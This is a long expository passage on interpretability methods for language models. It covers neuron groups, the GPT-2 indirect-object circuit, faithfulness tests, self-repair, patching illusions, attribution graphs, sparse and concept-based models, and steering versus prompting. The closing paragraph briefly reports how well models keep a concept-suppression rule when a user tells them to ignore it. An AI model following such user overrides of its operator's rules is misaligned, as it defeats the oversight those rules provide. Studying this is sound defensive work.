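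The essay also reports an intervention, which goes beyond labeling neurons. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead, it was 0.91. Yavuz calls this a genuine causal experiment but notes that the essay doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group or removed the neurons.

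He ran a similar test on three smaller models, using his own riddles and groups of 12 neurons. Overwriting a group with its activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, made the model favor the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting random neurons never did. But activations from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the group rather than inserting "Simba". The group therefore matters to the answer, but the test doesn't confirm that "Lion King" is the right label for what it does.

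*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support common computations, such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons, less than 1 per cent of a layer, passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons can be useful units of explanation. The other prompts may require larger groups, groups spread over several layers or a better search.

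Nanda's other objection would apply even if the 90 per cent figure were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because its role may depend on which other neurons are active at the same time. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks. Labelling each neuron separately would miss such combinations.

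## Removing and exchanging parts of a circuit

Researchers can label a neuron accurately without knowing what it contributes when many others are active. In circuit research, they instead start with one task the model can perform, look for the parts that perform it, and test their selection by removing parts or exchanging activations between inputs.

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured the *logit difference*, which is the right name's score minus the other name's score before the final softmax. It averaged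 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

The logit difference compares only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent, since the sentence could also continue with "the" or "his". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the model on this task, presumably because it counts an answer as right only when the name is more probable than every other token.

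### From the repeated name to the answer

According to Wang and colleagues, the model identifies the name that occurs twice, excludes it and outputs the other one. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* put most of their attention weight on the first "John" and record its position. Other heads reach the same result in two steps. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went", and *induction heads* at the second "John" find it there.

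The remaining steps happen at the last token, "to". Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) read the information stored at the second "John" and use it to change the queries of the *name mover heads*. As a result, the name movers put less attention weight on "John" and most of it on "Mary" (0.59 on average), and they copy "Mary" to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the correct name. Including a group of backup heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

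Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They let this change reach only the part of the model they were studying and kept the other heads at their original values. Replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, so they identified these as the name movers. They then searched for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they searched for heads that fed into the S-inhibition heads.

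The researchers also tested whether name movers copy whatever they attend to, by passing names through each head's value and output matrices. The name appeared among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. So for these heads, a large attention weight on a name means that the head raises that name's score. Attention weights averaged over a whole model would not support such a specific conclusion.

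If the account is right that the model rules out the repeated name, the model should also make more errors when both names occur twice. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. The share of sentences in which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand the errors, because the S-inhibition heads put weight on the second "Mary" too.

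### Faithfulness and the two-path problem

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of its original value, which is the circuit's *faithfulness* score. But they left all the feed-forward layers in place, and GPT-2 can't do the task if every feed-forward layer after the first is removed. The score therefore reflects the 26 heads together with a large amount of unexplained computation.

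A high faithfulness score also doesn't mean that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a network has two separate paths, A and B, that can both detect a repeated name, and its output is 1 if either path detects one:

| Path removed | Output when a name repeats |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Suppose a network computes A OR B, where A and B are separate paths that can each produce the output alone. When both are active, a researcher who removes one path at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. A researcher who keeps only A will find that it reproduces the network's output perfectly, and will have no reason to look for B, even though B is also a cause.

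Wang and colleagues use an example like this to motivate two further tests. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar after the same parts are removed from both. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of parts in the circuit. Then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of *K*. If the proposed circuit is A alone and *K* is also A, the circuit outputs 0 but the model still outputs 1, because it has B. *Minimality* requires every part to make a difference after some other set of parts has been removed. Path A passes this test in a circuit that contains both paths, because it matters once B is gone.

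Trying every set *K* would take too long, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the completeness test. It did better on minimality, where every head had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

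They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. Choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller one, although it was more obviously incomplete.

### Swapping a variable between two sentences

Removing a part shows how the model performs without it, but exchanging its activations can show what information it carries. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed a general way to do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some activations, and swaps those activations between inputs (an *interchange intervention*) to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

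For the Mary and John sentence, a simple algorithm needs one variable, *P*:

P = the place of the repeated name (1 for the first name, 2 for the second)

answer = the name in the other place

"John" is the second name and repeats, so *P* is 2 and the answer is the first name, "Mary". In another sentence, "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", *P* is 1 and the answer is "Tom". If we replace the first sentence's *P* with the *P* from this one, the algorithm outputs "John", the second name in the first sentence. This is a good test because "John" is not the right answer to either sentence.

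The researcher next guesses which activations correspond to *P*, for example the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The researcher saves these outputs from the Anna sentence, writes them into the run on the Mary sentence, and lets the model compute the rest. If the heads carry *P*, the model should now rate "John" as more likely than "Mary". If they instead carry the identity of the repeated name, they will make the name movers avoid "Anna", which isn't in the Mary sentence, so "John" should gain no advantage over "Mary".

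Wang and colleagues ran swaps of this kind, and the average logit differences were:

| Information about the repeated name | Place unchanged | Place reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The Anna sentence corresponds to the −1.96, so the model did give "John" the higher score. Reversing the place changed which name scored higher in every row. But the rows also differ, so the heads carry some information about which name it is too. The whole table is close to 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 or −1 for the place and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the name, so the place counts for more than twice as much as the name.

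When an algorithm predicts the results of such swaps across many pairs of inputs, researchers call it a *causal abstraction* of the network. This claim is much stronger than saying that the network and the algorithm give the same answers, because it also covers the intermediate steps. How much stronger it is depends on what the experimenter measures. An experimenter who recorded only which name won on average would find that *P* explains all six results and would miss the signal about the name. Other algorithms may also pass the same swaps.

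### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues made several choices to arrive at 87 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices one at a time and found that the same circuit could score above 100 per cent or below 0. A score above 100 means that the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

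Researchers can remove whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads. Removing connections matches the original hypothesis better, and when Miller and colleagues did this, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they removed parts at every token position rather than only at the positions the circuit left out. Scores were also lower when the replacement activations came from another sentence instead of an average over many sentences, although for connections this difference was not statistically significant.

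The faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so faithfulness is 100 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the real circuit the second way. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names almost equal logits and the calculation divides by a number close to zero. But scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular sentence.

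Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly determines the task. Setting a head's output to zero deletes everything the head contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over sentences with other names keeps that information and deletes only the information about which name it should be. The first method finds a circuit for producing a name and choosing the right one, while the second finds a circuit for the choice alone, so both results can be correct. Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so it isn't just a result of our ignorance about GPT-2. A claim about "the circuit for indirect objects" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the removed parts.

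Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed statistical tests as a more objective standard for circuits. An ideal circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. When it is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections, meaning connections whose removal has no more effect than removing one that the researchers added at random.

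Four circuits that people had found in trained transformers were put through three tests. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for completing a range of years with a later year failed all three. The other two circuits came from toy models. One, for repeating earlier text, passed two tests, and the other, for completing Python documentation, passed one.

These tests are demanding, and failing them doesn't make a circuit worthless. A circuit that recovers 87 per cent of the logit difference will probably fail the first test because it scores lower than the model on most sentences. Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. But about 20 per cent of its connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness, as could about 50 per cent of those in the year circuit. So the published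 circuits identify important parts of the network, but their boundaries are imprecise.

### When later parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers in the original study, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name to the output. These are the circuit's backup heads. This resembles the OR example, except that the second path becomes important only after the first is removed. The small drop would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in a normal run.

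Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that such compensation is common and isn't limited to this one task. They removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text, and compared each head's *direct effect* with the effect of removing it. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later parts. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and nothing else reacts, removing the head should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *self-repair*.

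Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot apply a simple correction to their ablation results, such as assuming that the model always repairs 70 per cent of the damage.

Part of the repair needs no backup mechanism at all. Before computing the final scores, these models divide the vector by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. A head that supports the likely next token usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is amplified. The change in the score is

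(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows the removal of the name movers in the indirect-object task. When earlier heads have raised a name's score, these heads lower it. Without the name movers there is less to lower, so the negative heads reduce the right answer's score by less. The backup heads work differently, so "self-repair" covers several processes with the same result.

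Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar problem by removing parts in combination. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both halves, its activity did not recover before the delay ended. The comparison showed that each half could maintain the plan and restore the other. A researcher who had silenced the area in only one half might have concluded that it wasn't needed.

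### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Besides missing important parts because of redundancy, researchers can mistake an unused part for an important one when they patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole head or layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output exactly as intended even if the model never used that direction for the task.

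Their argument can be shown with an activation that has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would affect which name the model outputs, but it is always 0 on these sentences. The first coordinate is *disconnected* and the second is *dormant*, so neither plays any part in how the model does the task.

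Now let sentence A have the activation (1, 0) and sentence B the activation (−1, 0), and patch from A into B along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along *v* means changing B's activation until its dot product with *v* equals A's. The dot products are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so

patched B = (−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither sentence, and the output changes. The diagonal direction seems to have both of the properties we wanted, but it differs between the two sentences only because of the first coordinate and affects the output only because of the second. Patching along either coordinate alone would leave the output unchanged.

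Researchers often use an automatic search to find a direction whose patch has the desired effect, and nothing in the search excludes such combinations. Makelov and colleagues ran one on GPT-2 small and found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts that exchange information. Feed-forward layers are especially vulnerable because the next matrix maps many directions in their hidden activations to zero.

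Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by slightly changing the parameters of one layer. The same effect may explain why such edits can work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it could succeed by activating a dormant path.

None of this rules out patching directions. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the names' place that appeared genuine. It was where the earlier study of the circuit had led them to expect it, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the disconnected coordinate from *v* and patching again would expose the illusion. The remaining direction is (0, 1), along which the two sentences don't differ,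 so the patch would no longer have an effect.

### A part can matter without doing what its name says

Even when a part is involved in a behaviour, the effect of removing it doesn't show what the part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's *causal relevance*, which means that altering it changes the behaviour, from its *causal role*, which is the operation it performs. In one example, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect occurred partly because silencing the region disturbed other regions that receive its signals, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first experiment that the silenced region generates the song.

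Yavuz used questions about capital cities to find neurons in a language model that were relevant to the answers but carried no detectable information about any capital. "Capital-city neurons" would therefore have been a bad name for them.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and working out what else follows from it, including which later quantities should change and which should not. Wang and colleagues did something like this with the induction heads, which are named for another behaviour, helping to continue a repeated sequence by predicting the token that came next the last time. In the indirect-object circuit, their output seems to encode the position of the first "John". If so, changing that position in their output should matter, but changing only the name should not. When Wang and colleagues tested the induction and duplicate token heads together,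 swapping in outputs with a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as the same swap in the S-inhibition heads did. Swapping in a different name at the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

So the name "induction head" correctly described the pattern these heads detect but was misleading about what they contribute here. "Negative name mover" has a similar problem, because it describes the direction in which these heads push the output but not their role. Wang and colleagues could only guess that the heads prevent overconfidence. The later finding that they push down whatever earlier heads have pushed up explains more about their role, because it predicts that they will become less active when the name movers are removed.

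### Attribution graphs of Claude

The indirect-object study took a lot of manual work on a small model and left the feed-forward layers unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that includes those layers, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method uses a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where one feature might respond to his name and another to sport, and together they activate a feature for discussions of basketball. Replacing all the feed-forward layers with transcoders produces a *replacement model* whose parts are easier to label.

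For each prompt, the researchers add a correction to the replacement model for everything the transcoders miss, and fix the attention weights at the values Claude computed. The corrected model then gives the same output as Claude on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product, so the researchers can add influences up. An *attribution graph* shows the features with the largest influences and the connections between them. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by changing the corresponding directions in Claude itself.

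The best-known test used a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the new line ended in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme, and the words before it changed to suit the new ending. This is good evidence that the feature served as a plan, because a feature that merely raised the probability of "green" would not be expected to affect the earlier words.

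Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, the graph covers only part of the computation, and the corrections for missing activity are unexplained.

A graph that treats the attention weights as fixed can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. That choice is the central step in the Mary and John sentence, where the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' attention weights. With those weights fixed, the graph would show "Mary" being copied to the output, but not how the model ruled out "John".

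### Networks designed to be easier to check

These difficulties arise partly because training does not require a network to have separable parts, so some researchers have changed the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the parameters had to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers have far fewer paths to examine.

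One of their tasks was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when they removed everything outside this circuit, but failed when they removed the few connections inside it. The circuit is also small enough for a researcher to follow every step, whereas the indirect-object circuit includes whole feed-forward layers whose inner workings nobody has analyzed.

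For a given model size, making the parameters sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The tasks were also simple and chosen by hand. An explanation of a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary model that does the same task, although the paper reports some preliminary attempts to link the two.

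Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a different approach at a much larger scale. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and their Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters. They annotated over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to express its predictions in terms of them. Before the model computes its output scores, a special module writes the final vector as a sum of known concepts, an unknown part and a remainder. In simplified form, the score of a token *y* is then

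score(y) = Σ cᵢ(eᵢ · W_y) + (u + r) · W_y

where cᵢ is the strength of concept *i*, eᵢ is its direction, *u* and *r* are the unknown part and the remainder, and W_y is the output vector for the token. For the review "The film was not good", one could read off exactly how much a "criticism" concept added to the score of "negative", and remove that amount to see what changes.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that larger models routed more of each prediction through the named concepts. These are the company's own figures, on measures it designed, but they suggest that this kind of constraint need not ruin a model's performance.

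However, the decomposition is exact only for the last step. The concept module contains 4 per cent of the parameters, and it doesn't explain how the earlier layers determined that the review was critical. To find out whether they combined "not" with "good" or just reacted to "not", a researcher would still have to remove or exchange activations in those layers and deal with the problems of redundancy and compensation. The exact sum also doesn't guarantee that a concept matches its label. The "criticism" direction could also carry information about a review's length or style without making its contribution to the score any less exact.

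## Steering, detection and auditing compared with simpler methods

A researcher who understands part of a network should be able to use that knowledge, for example to change the model's answers, detect a topic in a conversation or find a fault left by training. But people can often do these things without looking inside the model, by rewriting the prompt, counting words or asking the model many questions. In many direct comparisons, these simpler methods have worked better than methods based on the model's internals.

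### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering replaces the activation vector *h* at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is a direction that is supposed to correspond to a concept or behaviour, and the number α sets the strength of the push. The later layers then process h′ as usual. The parameters stay the same.

Researchers often get *v* from pairs of texts. In the version that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B, and one of them shows the target behaviour, such as flattering the user. The researcher records the activations at the answer letter, once with each answer, and averages the differences over all the questions:

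v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ from the other answer. The letter that marks the behaviour varies at random, because otherwise *v* might only be a direction for the letter "A".

Another source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which supplies a direction for each of its features. Researchers can add that direction, or they can *clamp* the feature by fixing its activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the clamping procedure, in which the researcher changes one number in the SAE's list, reconstructs the vector, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, so the result is

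h′ = h + (c − z)d

where *z* is the feature's original activation, *c* is the chosen value and *d* is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the input.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known demonstration of steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and, when asked about its physical form, said that it was the bridge.

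This shows that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, which adds to the evidence for the label because the same feature also responds to the bridge. But no ordinary text had activated the feature nearly that strongly, and later layers may treat such an extreme value differently. The demonstration therefore doesn't show what the feature does when Claude reads, say, a travel guide. A better test of its normal role would set the feature to zero on passages about the bridge and check whether Claude loses facts about this bridge but keeps those about the Brooklyn Bridge. This edit would be less artificial because zero is a normal value for an SAE feature.

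### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues examined how much the effect of a steering vector varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured the target answer's score minus the other answer's at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call *steerability*, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

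An average can hide many failures. Suppose the slope is 2 on 60 questions and −1 on the other 40. The average is

(60 × 2 − 40 × 1)/100 = 0.8

which looks like success, although the vector pushes the model the wrong way on 40 per cent of the questions. Tan and colleagues found wide variation of this kind for every behaviour they tested. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

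Some of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. On one dataset the model was easier to steer when the target answer was B, and on another when it was A. On questions about the model's persona, ease of steering often depended on whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No". This happened even though the training questions were balanced. Part of the effect of a vector labelled "self-awareness" may therefore come from the layout of the question.

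They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training pairs. Steering worked better when the differences h⁺ − h⁻ pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated. In an extreme example of disagreement, two pairs have differences (3, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to (1, 0). Adding this average moves the first question towards the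 target answer and the second one away from it.

Braun's thesis on 36 such datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that steering is unreliable where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This would explain the failures even if the model does represent the behaviour. But the conclusion does count against calling the average vector "the model's direction for" that behaviour, as does Braun's finding that differently worded training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well.

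Even a reliable effect might not depend on the named direction, so researchers need a control vector for comparison. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the original direction remains in controls built like the steering vector but with randomised signs. Suppose a researcher gives each pair's difference a random sign before averaging. If there are four identical differences, they cancel in only 6 of the 16 possible sign combinations. In the other 10, the control still points along the original direction or directly against it. If that control also steers the model, the researcher may wrongly conclude that any vector would have steered it.

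### AxBench

None of these results shows whether steering works better than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it, which should if anything have helped the SAEs.

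For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers. The methods that need training used these 144 examples. The detection test also included harder cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a hard case might be a passage about savings banks.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

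3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer with any grade of 0 scores 0, as when a model only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four settings. A detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that lacks it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

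| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
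| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting won the steering test, scoring higher than the labelled SAE feature in 94.5 per cent of comparisons (counting ties as half). Subtracting one average from another also beat the SAE features on both tests, although it needs only 144 examples and almost no computation.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly useless for steering. An example with two numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the activation is (s + n, n), where *s* is the strength of the concept and *n* is an unrelated quantity. A probe can recover *s* exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But raising *s* by 1 changes the activation by (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction instead gives (s + n + 1, n − 1), which raises *s* by 2 and also lowers *n* by 1. The difference of averages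 would be (1, 0) here, provided that *n* has the same average in both groups.

The SAE results show the same gap. Using labelled examples to choose a feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. "Feature for concept X" can therefore mean a good detector of X or a good way to produce X, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

Some of these comparisons also reveal little about a model's internals. In detection, counting words in the text scored 0.914, only 0.028 below the best method, without access to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to statistical quirks of text written by language models. A probe that scored 0.94 might have relied on the same quirks.

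They also accept that automatic labelling puts the SAEs at a disadvantage. It tends to describe particular words and miss broader concepts, so a feature may have failed because its label was wrong. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, although other studies have found that steering can produce the desired behaviour but weaken general capabilities.

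### Better features and better vectors

Several later papers argue that AxBench underestimated steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench chose its SAE features badly. It distinguishes *input features*, which are active on words related to their direction, from *output features*, which make the model produce such words. One feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". When it was strongly amplified, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature's direction was unrelated to the words that activated it, but amplifying it led to a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

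To find output features, they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplify one feature and measure how likely the words associated with its direction become. This takes one run per feature. Features in early layers were mostly input features, output features appeared mainly in later layers, and few features did well on both measures. Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model without the features that had low output scores:

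| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came from the rerun. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.247 before they filtered anything out and by another 0.083 with the strictest filter. They suggest that the different instructions or an inconsistent grader may explain the first rise. If so, many of the smaller gaps in AxBench are not worth interpreting. Filtering also leaves some concepts without a feature, whereas a prompt can mention any concept. In their wider sample, even a lenient threshold removed about 60 per cent of the features.

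Other work also suggests that steering depends on how features are chosen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved steering in three models by choosing features according to how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

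Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept at most 50 matches per site and used them to steer the larger Gemma model. On several sites, steering scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting scores also improved, possibly because the tags are simpler than the original labels.

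Their method also included a filter based on Arad's output score, but dropping it made only a modest difference. Without it, a label based only on when a feature was active correctly predicted what amplifying the feature would do, which is good evidence for the labels. This seems to conflict with the claim by Arad and colleagues that input activations are of little use for finding good steering features, but the two studies used different measures. Arad and colleagues compared single words, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topics of whole posts, and a feature that follows a topic may be more likely to influence what the model writes about.

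The largest gains came from training the vector directly. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the answer with the concept more likely, and removing it from the activations would favour the answer without it. This raised the steering score to 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The method beat prompting in one layer of the smallest model, by 0.756 to 0.698, but prompting scored higher on a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, by 1.547 to 1.269.

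Steering had a clearer advantage when the researchers wanted the model to avoid certain concepts and the user told it to ignore that rule. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.275 when the rule was placed before the user's message, and 0.734 when the concepts were suppressed with a trained vector, which the user's instructions can't remove. Larger models were more likely to abandon the written rule, presumably because they follow instructions better, including the user's. Without an attack, prompting was still the better way to suppress a concept.

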